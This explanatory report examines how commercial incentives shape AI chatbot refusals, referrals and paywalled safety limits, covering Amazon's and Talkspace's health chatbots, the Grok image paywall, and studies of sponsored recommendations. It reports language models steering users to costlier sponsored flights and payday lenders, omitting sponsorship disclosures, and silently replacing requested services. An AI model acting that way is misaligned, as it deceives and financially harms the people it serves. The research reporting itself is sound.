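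The more direct objection to Health AI and Tee is that the company selling the care also decides when its chatbot should stop answering. Arielle Trzcinski, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Fierce Healthcare that health care providers without similar tools risk "losing influence over patient decisions". Trzcinski was giving providers business advice, but critics worry about the same influence because a company that has it can earn money from both whether and where people seek care.

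Amazon could weaken the objection by letting users choose their clinician, as it lets them choose their pharmacy. Health AI could give the user a summary to take to any doctor and still offer a One Medical visit. That would preserve much of the benefit of the handoff, although an outside doctor might not see the patient as quickly.

### What the companies have not published

The companies have not published how often their chatbots refer users to paid care, how many of those users needed it, or whether staff have referral targets. Harris told investors that Talkspace does not usually disclose traffic or conversion figures for its main service. Talkspace's guidance on Tee also omits how often the chatbot cancels a subscription and sends the user to therapy.

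Amazon has described Health AI in a few general statements. Diamond said that it meets users' needs with "a very high rate of success", and that human clinicians need to review only a fraction of the interactions that Amazon's software evaluates. The second statement is about quality control, so it does not show how many users Health AI sends to One Medical.

After a Prime member's fifth free visit, the price rises to $29, while the member's medical needs may be much the same. If Health AI acts in the member's interest, it should then recommend slightly fewer visits for minor problems. A rise in referrals would be a warning sign, although members who use all five visits might also be getting sicker. Only Amazon has the records needed to compare referrals before and after the price change.

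In late 2024, Seattle hired Talkspace to provide free therapy to young people. The contract was for human therapists and did not involve Tee. *Millions Spent, Few Served* (Plevin, 2026) reports that company data showed Talkspace had served few young people while taking in millions of dollars. On the February earnings call, Cohen had named Seattle among the youth programmes delivering "strong measurable impact".

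## Safety limits that lift when the user pays

Health AI and Tee send users to human clinicians. A chatbot can also refuse a request and then offer to fulfill it itself if the user buys the operator's subscription. In the rash example, the retailer's assistant would tell most customers that it can't safely assess a spreading rash, but would assess it for anyone on a $10 monthly plan, even though the risk of a wrong answer would be the same for both groups.

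The best-known case involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and its image tools on the social network X.

### The Grok paywall

People can use Grok on its own website and app or on X, where they can tag the @Grok account in a public thread and get a public reply. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) reports that on 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures of other people, and that within days users were getting Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children.

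On 9 January, Grok began telling non-subscribers that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. (The Canadian regulator dates the change to 8 January.) According to 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*, the reply continued, "You can subscribe to unlock these features." A subscription cost $8 a month.

That reply included no safety reason, but X gave one the following week. Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reports that X described the paywall as an "extra layer of protection". DW, the German broadcaster, reports that the paywall was meant to keep anonymous users from abusing the tool.

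The paywall applied only to the @Grok account. Gilmour (2026) reported in *X limits Grok AI image generation feature to paid users* that people without a subscription could still make images on the separate app and website. The "Edit Image" button on X led to that website. Subscribers could still tag Grok under a stranger's photograph and ask for a sexualised version, according to 404 Media, and the result appeared in public.

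The British prime minister's office called the change "insulting" to victims and said it turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". A European Commission spokesman said the change didn't resolve the Commission's concern, which was about the images regardless of who paid for them.

X and xAI later told the Canadian regulator that on 8 January they had also stopped @Grok from making sexualised images of identifiable people. This claim is hard to reconcile with what 404 Media found. On 14 January, the companies extended the block to the rest of Grok and said it covered paying subscribers too. X also began blocking all users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing in places where such images are illegal. By June, xAI had closed the main image section of its separate app to non-subscribers and limited how much they could make in the chat section.

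### What regulators did

Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but has not yet reached a decision. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that the law limits Ofcom's power to investigate standalone chatbots. Ofcom therefore had the least power over the Grok app, the part of Grok that xAI left open to non-subscribers.

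The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the case was still undecided in early December, and that X had filed three annual risk reports under the law without assessing Grok in any of them.

In June, the Canadian regulator found that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law. It recommended that they suspend the image tool until they could show their safeguards worked. The companies said a suspension wasn't warranted but agreed to other measures, including yearly outside audits. IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* reports that the commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said his office lacks the powers to enforce the law effectively.

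An EU ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies must build in adequate technical safeguards, and Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Both limit what a system will produce, whereas a subscription requirement only limits who can use it.

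### Whether payment made Grok safer

X's defenders could argue that payment makes users traceable, deters casual abuse and reduces the number of people with access.

Subscribers give the company a name and payment details, which could help it or the police find someone who makes an illegal image. But Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, says in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) that people can easily give false information or use temporary payment methods, and that tracing helps only after someone has made the image. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whom Grok users targeted, told Nolan that many of the accounts involved already belonged to verified users.

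xAI had itself treated a free login as a way to trace abuse. Its privacy assessment, which the Canadian regulator quotes, explains that Grok limited the number of requests from people who weren't logged in. Anyone who wanted to misuse it heavily would then probably need an account, which xAI could block. A payment card may reveal more than a login, but xAI could have asked for a card without charging it.

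The evidence on deterrence comes from Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou's *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), which draws on public conversations with @Grok between 19 February and 27 March, when the paywall was in place. In 1,526 of the 50,041 image conversations the researchers could analyse (3.05%), a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok made it. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so some may have consented. Unless people bypassed the paywall, paying subscribers made all of these requests.

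Nine accounts made about a fifth of the 1,526 requests, or roughly 34 each, in only a sample of Grok's activity. If payment had made abusers easy to trace and X had acted quickly, these accounts should have been among the first suspended. X told the Canadian regulator that it suspended repeat offenders, but Fontana and colleagues don't report what happened to these nine.

The argument that fewer users means less abuse is more persuasive. Nolan notes that the vast majority of X's users lost access to @Grok's image tools. The Canadian regulator cites an analysis by the nonprofit AI Forensics in which more than half of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January contained people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share was close to 10%. The paywall may have contributed to the drop, but the companies say they introduced the block on sexualised images on the same day, so the figures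 can't separate the two effects.

X's own figure also lacks a baseline. X told the regulator in March that its measures together had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but the regulator objected that X had not given the starting number.

The paywall also blocked many harmless requests. A non-subscriber who asked @Grok for a picture of a birthday cake got the same refusal as one who asked it to undress a classmate. In early January, this may have seemed an acceptable trade-off for a quick response. The researcher Genevieve Oh, whom Nolan cites, found that 85% of @Grok's images over one 24-hour period were sexualised. But in Fontana and colleagues' later sample, about 97% of image conversations fell outside their definition of abuse, and X still required a subscription for all of them.

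These figures complicate the accusation that X was selling abuse. Only 4.2% of the people in the sample who asked for images made abusive requests, so most of the paywall's income probably came from people making ordinary pictures. X also told subscribers within a week that the new block applied to them, which a company trying to profit from sexualised images would have had little reason to do. The figures better fit the criticism that X used an emergency to put a popular free feature behind a subscription, though no public evidence shows whether X intended this.

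### Identity checks without a fee

Some companies check users' identities before unlocking a sensitive feature but don't require a subscription. OpenAI introduced such a check in April 2025 for organisations that want to build products on some of its most advanced models. Someone from the organisation submits a government-issued ID, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI charges for using the models, but not for the check. The 90-day limit makes it harder for someone OpenAI has blocked to return under another name, whereas a person with several payment cards could open several subscriptions.

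X takes a similar approach in Britain, where it restricts pornographic posts for accounts that have not completed an age check. Ofcom found that unchecked accounts could still access some of this material under specific conditions, and X fixed the problem after Ofcom raised it. Even so, the check tested whether the user was an adult, which was the relevant fact.

In Britain, people must be 18 to have a credit card, so Ofcom's guidance accepts a credit card check as one way to prove age. The company only has to confirm that the card is valid. A subscription is weaker evidence of age, because a teenager may be able to pay for it with a debit card or gift card.

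Identity checks have drawbacks too. The company has to store or process sensitive documents, and some people have no suitable ID or have good reasons to remain anonymous. But the company can make the check stricter when the danger is greater, and it earns nothing by refusing more requests.

### Companion apps

Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, have long sold intimacy as a paid feature. By early 2023, for example, free users of Replika, made by the US company Luka, could receive a blurred "spicy selfie" from their companion with an offer to subscribe. The subscription cost about $70 a year and also unlocked romantic and sexual conversation.

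In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. Among other problems, the app asked new users for a name, an email address and their gender, but had no way of checking their age. Luka then removed the sexual content for everyone, including people who had paid for it. In March, it restored the content for users who had joined before 1 February.

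Replika's paywall differs from Grok's in whom the content can hurt. A sexual conversation with a fictional partner involves no other real person, so the risk falls mostly on the adult who subscribes. Luka also openly sold a premium feature, and a blurred picture is plainly an advertisement. The main objection is to the sales method, because the offer comes from a character the user may be attached to, at a moment when they may find it hard to refuse.

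### Why companies limit the cheaper version

Outside safety, companies often make a cheaper version of a product worse on purpose. *Damaged Goods*, a 1996 paper by the economists Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee, analyses this practice. One of its examples is an IBM laser printer that printed five pages a minute instead of ten. It was almost identical to the faster model, but IBM had added instructions that made it pause.

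Deneckere and McAfee showed that this can benefit everyone. Suppose an image tool costs nothing to run and has 100 professional users and 100 casual ones. Professionals would pay up to $20 a month for the full version and $6 for a limited one, and casual users would pay up to $8 and $5. If the company sells only the full version, it earns the most, $2,000, by charging $20, which excludes the casual users. If it adds a limited version at $5, it has to lower the full price to $19, because a professional would otherwise gain $1 by switching. It then earns $2,400, professionals save a dollar, and casual users get a tool they otherwise wouldn't have.

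With 300 casual users, however, the company would have charged everyone $8 for the full version and earned $3,200. Adding the limited version raises its income to $3,400, but professionals now pay $19 instead of $8, and casual users get a worse product. Whether the limited version helps users therefore depends on what the company would have offered without it.

The company also gains by making the limited version less attractive to professionals. If they valued it at $5 instead of $6, none would gain by switching to it, and the company could again charge $20 for the full version.

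Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to a chatbot company with no competitors that sells subscriptions and shows ads. Each user places a value between 0 and 1 on the quality of its answers, and the company can't observe that value. Improving service for users with low values gives users with higher values a reason to switch to a cheaper plan, so the company has to lower its higher prices. Ji and colleagues subtract this loss from the user's value to get what economists call a virtual value. If users' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a user with value θ has a virtual value of 2θ − 1, which is negative for the lower half of users. A company that relied on subscriptions alone would give that half no useful service.

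Advertising can change this, because users who pay nothing still bring in money, and a better chatbot makes their attention worth more to advertisers. Some of these users therefore get a useful service. But when the company offers plans with some ads alongside ad-free ones, it makes the middle plans worse than they would be without advertising. It can then charge subscribers more for the same ad-free service, because their alternative is poorer. Ji and colleagues find that a moderate limit on advertising can leave users better off overall than a ban or no limit.

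In the model, quality covers which AI model a user gets, how much effort it spends on an answer and how many messages the user can send. An operator could also use refusals to make its free version less attractive. The free version could decline the requests that subscribers care about most, while answering everything else well enough to keep people looking at ads.

### Why a safety reason changes the question

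A slow printer harms nobody, and IBM didn't claim that the pauses protected buyers. An operator that limits its free version for commercial reasons can be just as open about it, so that users know why they are getting less, even though they may dislike the price.

An operator that refuses a request for safety reasons but answers it for paying users has to explain why payment makes answering less dangerous. If it doesn't, either the operator is selling something it considers unsafe or danger wasn't the real reason for the refusal. If payment helps only because it identifies the user, a free identity check would work as well. The fee is easier to defend when it funds protection, such as staff who review risky requests. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, so Grok could have used more such staff. X would still need to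 show that the subscription income went to this work.

It also matters who bears the risk. A customer who pays for an assessment of their own rash can accept the chance of error, provided the retailer is honest about it, but a Grok subscriber can't accept a risk on behalf of the woman in the photograph. She receives none of the money, and the image harms her just as much whether or not its maker paid $8.

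An operator can also keep a safety limit for the income after the reason for the limit has weakened, because refusing fewer requests would sell fewer subscriptions. xAI improved its filters after January and also extended the paywall to its separate app. It may have doubted that the filters were good enough, as the Canadian regulator did, or it may have wanted the subscriptions.

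## What language models do when a referral pays their operator

xAI decided who had to pay for Grok's image tools, and the software applied its decision to everyone. An operator can also write a looser instruction, such as "favour our partners", and leave the language model to decide how far to go with each customer. Researchers have tested how models respond to instructions like this when people ask about flights, homework and money.

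Under OpenAI's rules, a model given such an instruction should generally promote the partners, as in the Acme example, but it should not mislead customers about why unless the operator has marked the instruction as confidential.

### Recommending the more expensive flight

Wu and colleagues told a model acting as a travel assistant that it worked for a flight-booking website, and asked it in mild terms to favour three sponsoring airlines. One version of the system prompt read, "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". A customer then asked for a same-day flight from New York to Mumbai. The model had to suggest one of two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one for $500 to $699. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's preference for a particular airline would not distort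 the results.

The study tested 23 models from seven families, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. The reasoning setting determined whether the model worked through the problem before answering. Some customers had well-paid jobs, such as neurosurgeon, while others worked in a warehouse or a fast-food restaurant.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost about twice as much. Rewording the instruction made no significant difference.

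How far this counts as misconduct is debatable. A booking site may promote its partners, but the instruction was only a suggestion, and "displaying" a flight is not the same as recommending it. The test also left the models little room for compromise. When they answered without reasoning first, the prompt barred them from adding anything beyond the flight they suggested, so they couldn't mention the sponsorship or the cheaper flight.

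On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of well-off customers and 48.6% of poorer ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap was 57 percentage points. Reasoning raised the rate for well-off customers by 17.5 points on average, but had no clear effect for poorer ones.

An extra $750 matters less to a neurosurgeon than to a warehouse worker, so a model that gave some weight to the customer's interests might produce this pattern, though the neurosurgeon still gets nothing for the money. Wu and colleagues warn that customers might pretend to be poorer or richer to get a better deal from a chatbot. The Swiss dentists showed the opposite tendency on standard visits.

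Some models recommended flights that the customer could not pay for. When the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, the models suggested the more expensive, sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average. When the customer could afford neither, the rate was 31.5%.

### How much the size of the commission matters

In the referral formula, a larger margin lowers the threshold for a referral. Wu and colleagues tested whether models respond to money in this way by telling them the site's commission (1%, 10% or 20% of the fare) and how much money the customer had. They then fitted an equation to the models' choices:

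log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (c − s) / w + γ × r × s

Here c is the price of the cheaper flight, s the price of the sponsored one, w the customer's wealth and r the commission rate. The baseline α reflects how readily the model recommends the sponsored flight before the other terms come in. A high β means that the model responds strongly to the customer's loss as a share of their wealth, and a high γ that it responds strongly to the site's income. (The researchers also rescaled the last two terms to make them comparable.)

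Suppose the sponsored flight costs $1,350 and the other costs $600. A customer who chooses the sponsored one pays an extra $750, which is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000 but less than 0.4% for someone with $200,000. The site earns $13.50 at the lowest commission and $270 at the highest.

Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission. This may be partly because some models already recommended the sponsored flight almost every time, so a higher commission could not raise that rate much.

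*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, with 1,200 trials. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the share of sponsored recommendations by 78 to 80 percentage points. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by 5 points at most.

Unlike the referrer in the formula, these models acted on the instruction to favour a sponsor, and the amount at stake made little difference. If the same holds for health assistants, cutting the retailer's margin on a video visit from $40 to $4 would not change the assistant's replies unless the retailer also changed the system prompt.

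### When the model can do the job itself

The flight test covers only where the model sends users. Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model would help the user itself or send them to a sponsor, which is closer to the rash example. In the system prompt, they asked the model to promote three study services, Chegg, Brainly and Photomath, "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". A user then asked for help with the kind of maths problem that many current models solve almost perfectly.

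All ten models in this test tried to solve the problem every time, rather than hold back the answer to send the user to a sponsor. But several also promoted a study service, including Claude 4.5 Opus in 25% of replies and Grok 4.1 Fast in 47%. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick never did. For Gemini 3 Pro, the paper reports 39% in its results and 31% in its introduction, and its tables do not show which is right.

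Reasoning often made the plugs more common. Gemini 2.5 Flash promoted a service in 13% of replies without reasoning and 74% with it. A user who already has the solution doesn't need the service, so these plugs went beyond the instruction. They also did little harm, since the user could take the answer and ignore the plug.

This result offers only limited reassurance about health assistants. The prompt did not ask the models to withhold anything or suggest that the sponsors would earn more if they did. Users would also find it strange if a model refused to solve an ordinary maths problem, but they are used to health chatbots declining to diagnose. Finally, the researchers counted attempts, so their method would miss a health assistant that answers in general terms but leaves out the one detail the user needs.

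### Payday loans

Wu and colleagues then replaced the study services with Advance America and SpeedyCash, which make short-term, high-cost loans to people short of money. They kept the instruction to promote the sponsors when necessary for the user's benefit. The users in this test included people who had rent due in a few days, couldn't afford insulin for a younger brother, or had gambled away their savings.

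Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the lenders in at most 1% of replies. The other nine models suggested them at least 60% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning did so every time.

GPT-5.1 never promoted a study service to a user whose problem it could solve, but suggested a payday lender in 71% of replies to people who needed money. One explanation is that it applied the condition in the prompt both times. It could solve the maths problem but couldn't provide the rent money, so it may have treated only the lender as necessary.

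If so, an instruction that sounds careful could most affect people with a real need that the model can't meet, such as a customer with a worrying rash. The retailer could tell its assistant to offer a video visit only when the customer would benefit, and the assistant might still offer one to nearly everybody who described a symptom.

### Telling the customer who pays

In another test, the customer had already chosen the cheaper, unsponsored flight and asked to book it. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative in at least some trials. GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the customer and the reasoning setting, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time.

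Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. The models misled customers mainly by omission. When they brought up the sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and the price 21% of the time.

The table compares four of the models across the tests.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Promoted a study service | Suggested a payday lender | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
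|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 25% | 0–1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 39% or 31% | At least 60% | 65–74% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 0% | 71% | 89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 47% | At least 60% | 35–38% |

No model did well on everything. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the four to recommend the expensive flight, and it almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted. But it was also the least likely to disclose the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast pushed the sponsored flight hardest and was also the most open about the sponsorship.

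The system prompts didn't include an instruction to hide the sponsorship or mark the sponsorship instruction as confidential. GPT-5.1's failure to mention the sponsorship is therefore hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule on hidden instructions. OpenAI could reply that leaving out a fact does not always mislead, and that customers expect a booking site to have commercial partners. But a customer who had already picked a cheaper flight would probably want to know why the assistant was suggesting one at twice the price.

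### How well the results hold up

Maier and colleagues repeated the tests in May 2026 on twelve models. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and most of these were small. The other two were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which Wu and colleagues had also tested. The replication used 100 trials per model in each test, a quarter as many as in the original flight test, and mixed customers and reasoning settings together.

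The main findings held. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%, and all ten recommended it more often to well-off customers. They promoted a study service in 68% of replies to the maths problems, ranging from 1% for a small IBM model to 100% for two of Google's. GPT-4o did so 4% of the time.

In the payday-loan test, Maier and colleagues report that the open-weight models promoted the loans in 958 of 1,000 replies and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. These figures are probably somewhat too high. A program searched the replies for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against payday loans would count as promoting them. The researchers read 30 random replies and estimated that the overcount was below 2%. But 30 replies are too few to show that, because even if all 30 had been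 correct, the true error rate could have been as high as about 10%.

Other results depend on which language model does the scoring. Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies to the flight request. GPT-4o, which Wu and colleagues had used as a judge, classified 47% of the replies as recommending the sponsored flight, while the other two classified 65% and 71% that way. The judges disagreed even more about whether replies hid the sponsorship. Two found concealment in about a third of the replies, and the other in only 5%. The last column of the table is therefore less certain than the others.

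Maier and colleagues also report closely reproducing a baseline for GPT-3.5, with an α of 0.81, compared with the original 0.86. But these numbers appear to be on different scales. The original seems to be a probability of 86%, while the new one is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 69%. The replication supports the general pattern better than it supports this particular number.

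### What a customer or an operator can do about it

Maier and colleagues tested whether adding a sentence to the customer's request could undo the effect of the sponsorship. The most effective sentence asked the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut sponsored recommendations from 47% to 1% among the open-weight models, and from 53% to zero for the two OpenAI models. Asking the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors was nearly as effective. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser was less effective, and the open-weight models still recommended the sponsored flight 20% of the time.

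The request for a table worked partly because it included an instruction to choose on price. Both flights and their fares were in the conversation, so the model only had to compare them. A customer with a rash has no list of options to compare. The assistant is withholding advice and may have information only about the retailer's clinics. The customer could ask for the emergency signs and for other places to go, but Maier and colleagues tested their added sentences only on flights, where the operator's instruction was mild. A firm order not to discuss skin conditions might be much harder to override.

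The customer also has to know that the extra sentence is worth adding. Maier and colleagues want schools to teach this skill, and expect price-comparison services to limit what sponsors can charge. They accept that neither would help much when someone in financial distress needs money immediately. Frightened patients are probably no better able to shop around.

Operators can also instruct a model to protect customers, but the results are uneven. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interests, its rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%. Wu and colleagues gave the same kind of instruction to nine models, and most moved in the customer's favour. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often in almost every case, frequently more than 90% of the time. An operator that adds such an instruction would have to test whether it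 works on the model it uses.

### Drug advertisements in clinical cases

All of these tests used an explicit instruction to favour sponsors. A November 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, led by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, tested whether an advertisement would influence a model without such an instruction. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* that the researchers gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 physician-written clinical cases. Each model received the cases both alone and just after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement.

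In the main experiment in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), models had to choose one of four drugs for a patient. An advertisement described one of the drugs but contained no instruction to recommend it. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four combinations of model and case, the rate rose from zero to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure.

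The advertisement raised the rate by more than 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models. It had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models tested.

The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. They mostly changed which drug the model recommended when several were reasonable for the patient. A doctor who checked such a recommendation against clinical guidelines would find nothing wrong with it. The patient may still pay more, although the study did not examine costs, prescriptions or health outcomes.

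When the models explained their choice in their own words, they mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of responses, from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Jeannot reports that responses choosing the advertised drug contained 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other responses.

This is relevant to OpenAI's promise that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. In the study, the model read the advertisement before it answered. ChatGPT shows advertisements below its replies, and if the model never reads their text, they can't influence it in this way. If a health company pasted its promotions into the system prompt, its assistant would read them and could be influenced, even if the company never told it to recommend anything.

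### What models recommend without any sponsor

An operator may not need instructions or advertisements to promote its services if the model already tends to recommend them. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analysed conversations between patients and a chatbot, and recorded whether the chatbot recommended a treatment or test and whether it added a caution. When the chatbot discussed diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics. The chatbot usually raised these subjects without the patient asking about them.

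The study suggests that this pattern fits developers' incentives. A developer is more likely to face blame if someone takes the wrong drug on a chatbot's advice than if someone gets an unnecessary blood test. The pattern also fits GPT-5.2's over-triage. An operator that sold blood tests could profit from this tendency without mentioning the tests in the system prompt, so a search of its instructions would not reveal the practice.

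Training could also produce a preference for the developer's own products. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review of commercial influence on medical information, describes a study in which seven code-writing models systematically preferred certain providers. They sometimes replaced the service a user had requested without telling the user. In another study, models ranked AI products connected with their owners about 0.2 places higher than the products' test scores justified. This effect is small, and neither study was about health.

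Within consumer health, the review found two studies of commercial structure or repeated recommendations of particular brands. Neither showed systematic commercial steering, but two studies are too few to rule it out. The drug-advertisement study, which came out after the review, shows that models can be open to commercial influence on a medical choice. The researchers supplied the advertisement, so the study does not show that any company's health chatbot steers its users.

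### Testing an instruction to refuse

Wu and colleagues, like Maier and colleagues, told models to favour a sponsor but did not tell them to decline a request first. Their results are therefore better evidence of where a model sends people than of how often it turns them away. The instructions were also milder than a retailer's might be. A retailer could use the system prompt to order its assistant to decline every skin question, which would leave the model much less to decide.

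The models are also out of date, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer ones. Newer models do not necessarily favour customers more. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the larger and more advanced Claude and Gemini models recommended the sponsored flight less often than the weaker ones, but the larger and more advanced Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models recommended it more often.

Another problem is that researchers usually test models through an API, a connection for software, and write the system prompt themselves. These tests can show how a model responds to a given instruction, but not what Amazon or Talkspace has told its own chatbot. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations by ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries, argues for testing the websites that consumers use, since few people shop through an API.

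A more direct test could use the rash example and send the same customer messages to a model under four system prompts. The first would not mention the video visit, the second would give its price, and the third would ask the assistant to offer it when the customer would benefit. The fourth would order the assistant to decline questions about skin and offer the visit. Comparing the first three would show whether a commercial interest alone makes the model refuse more often. The fourth would show what reason appears in a refusal that the operator ordered.

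Such a test would need more trials than Wu and colleagues ran. If the assistant refused 20% of skin questions when the prompt didn't mention the visit and 25% when it did, the relative increase would be a quarter, which is within the range that GAO and Baker found among doctors who acquired scanners. Researchers would need about 1,100 messages per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 messages per prompt, they would have the same chance only if refusals rose to about 38%.

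Some of the messages should describe emergencies, because a model could follow the retailer's order exactly and leave out the emergency signs. The researchers would need to check whether the assistant still tells a customer with swollen lips to call 911 or offers them a $50 video visit.

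## How users respond to refusals and redirection

An assistant that tells a customer with swollen lips to call 911 has given the right advice, but the customer may not call. How people feel about a refusal doesn't determine whether they follow its advice, and the advice may not help even if they do. Researchers have often measured how people feel about refusals, less often what they do next, and rarely whether they end up better off.

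### Ratings of five kinds of reply

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate a chatbot's replies in eight exchanges each, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The researchers supplied the questions and gave participants a role to play. For example, a participant might ask about high-return investments as a financial adviser preparing a seminar, or as a fraudster planning a Ponzi scheme. The participant then read one of five kinds of reply, which the researchers had prepared in advance using GPT-4o.

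The table gives the average ratings implied by their results, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Reply | What it does | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Answers the question | 5.52 | 5.38 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information and leaves out the actionable detail, without saying that it refuses | 4.11 | 3.96 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with reasons | Declines and explains why | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.25 |
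| Redirection | Declines and offers related information | 2.78 | 2.59 | 3.58 |
| Flat refusal | Declines without a reason | 2.07 | 1.70 | 2.72 |

Of the refusal types, participants liked partial compliance best by a wide margin and flat refusal least. They were slightly less satisfied with redirection than with a refusal that gave reasons. They found redirection a little more helpful than a refusal with reasons, but clearly less transparent.

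Zheng and colleagues designed partial compliance to be vague and to create an illusion of cooperation, yet participants rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reasons. Participants may not have noticed that anything was missing.

Participants preferred a full answer whether their role was honest or malicious, and the role explained almost none of the variation in ratings. A low rating therefore doesn't show that the chatbot should have answered.

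Earlier experiments in *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared four ways of declining, in one study about technical limits and another about policy restrictions. People there also found brief refusals without a reason more frustrating and less useful, and they generally liked replies that diverted them to something else. Redirection may have done better than in Zheng and colleagues' study because it was compared only with other ways of declining, while Zheng and colleagues' participants also saw full and partial answers.

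Zheng and colleagues' participants were playing roles, such as a humorist asking for a list of classic jokes, so they lost nothing when they were refused. A real user with a spreading rash would still have the rash after a refusal. The redirections in the study also offered information on a safer topic rather than a paid service such as a clinic. The participants' ratings are therefore good evidence about how to word a refusal, but weak evidence about how people react to being sent to a paid service.

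Language models seldom use partial compliance, the kind of refusal that people like best. Zheng and colleagues found that nine models used it less often than other kinds of refusal, and that the software that scores replies during training often ranked it last. Li and colleagues found that 90% of refusals across all the models they tested were explicit. In the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the share of refusals that included an apology fell from more than 90% in early 2024 to at most 4% in early 2026.

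Li and colleagues also found that some referrals could offend users. When users asked for help with violence or sexual crimes, some models suggested a helpline or a mental health professional, which implied that the user was ill. About 40% of refusals in the self-harm category described the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude. The researchers did not test how users reacted to this wording.

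### Refusals compared with wrong answers

Users also dislike refusals when they ask their own questions. On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt and choose the better of two models' replies, or declare a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*. Ordinary replies won 36% of the time, refusals on technical grounds 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. Refusals did better when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when they were detailed and addressed what the user had written.

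The models did not refuse at random, so the prompts may explain part of the gap between technical and ethical refusals. Chatbot Arena users also see another model's reply beside the refusal, which the retailer's customers do not. But if people forgive "I can't" more readily than "I won't", an operator has a reason to present a business decision as a technical limit. "I can't assess a spreading rash" would lose the retailer less goodwill than "we would rather you paid for a visit".

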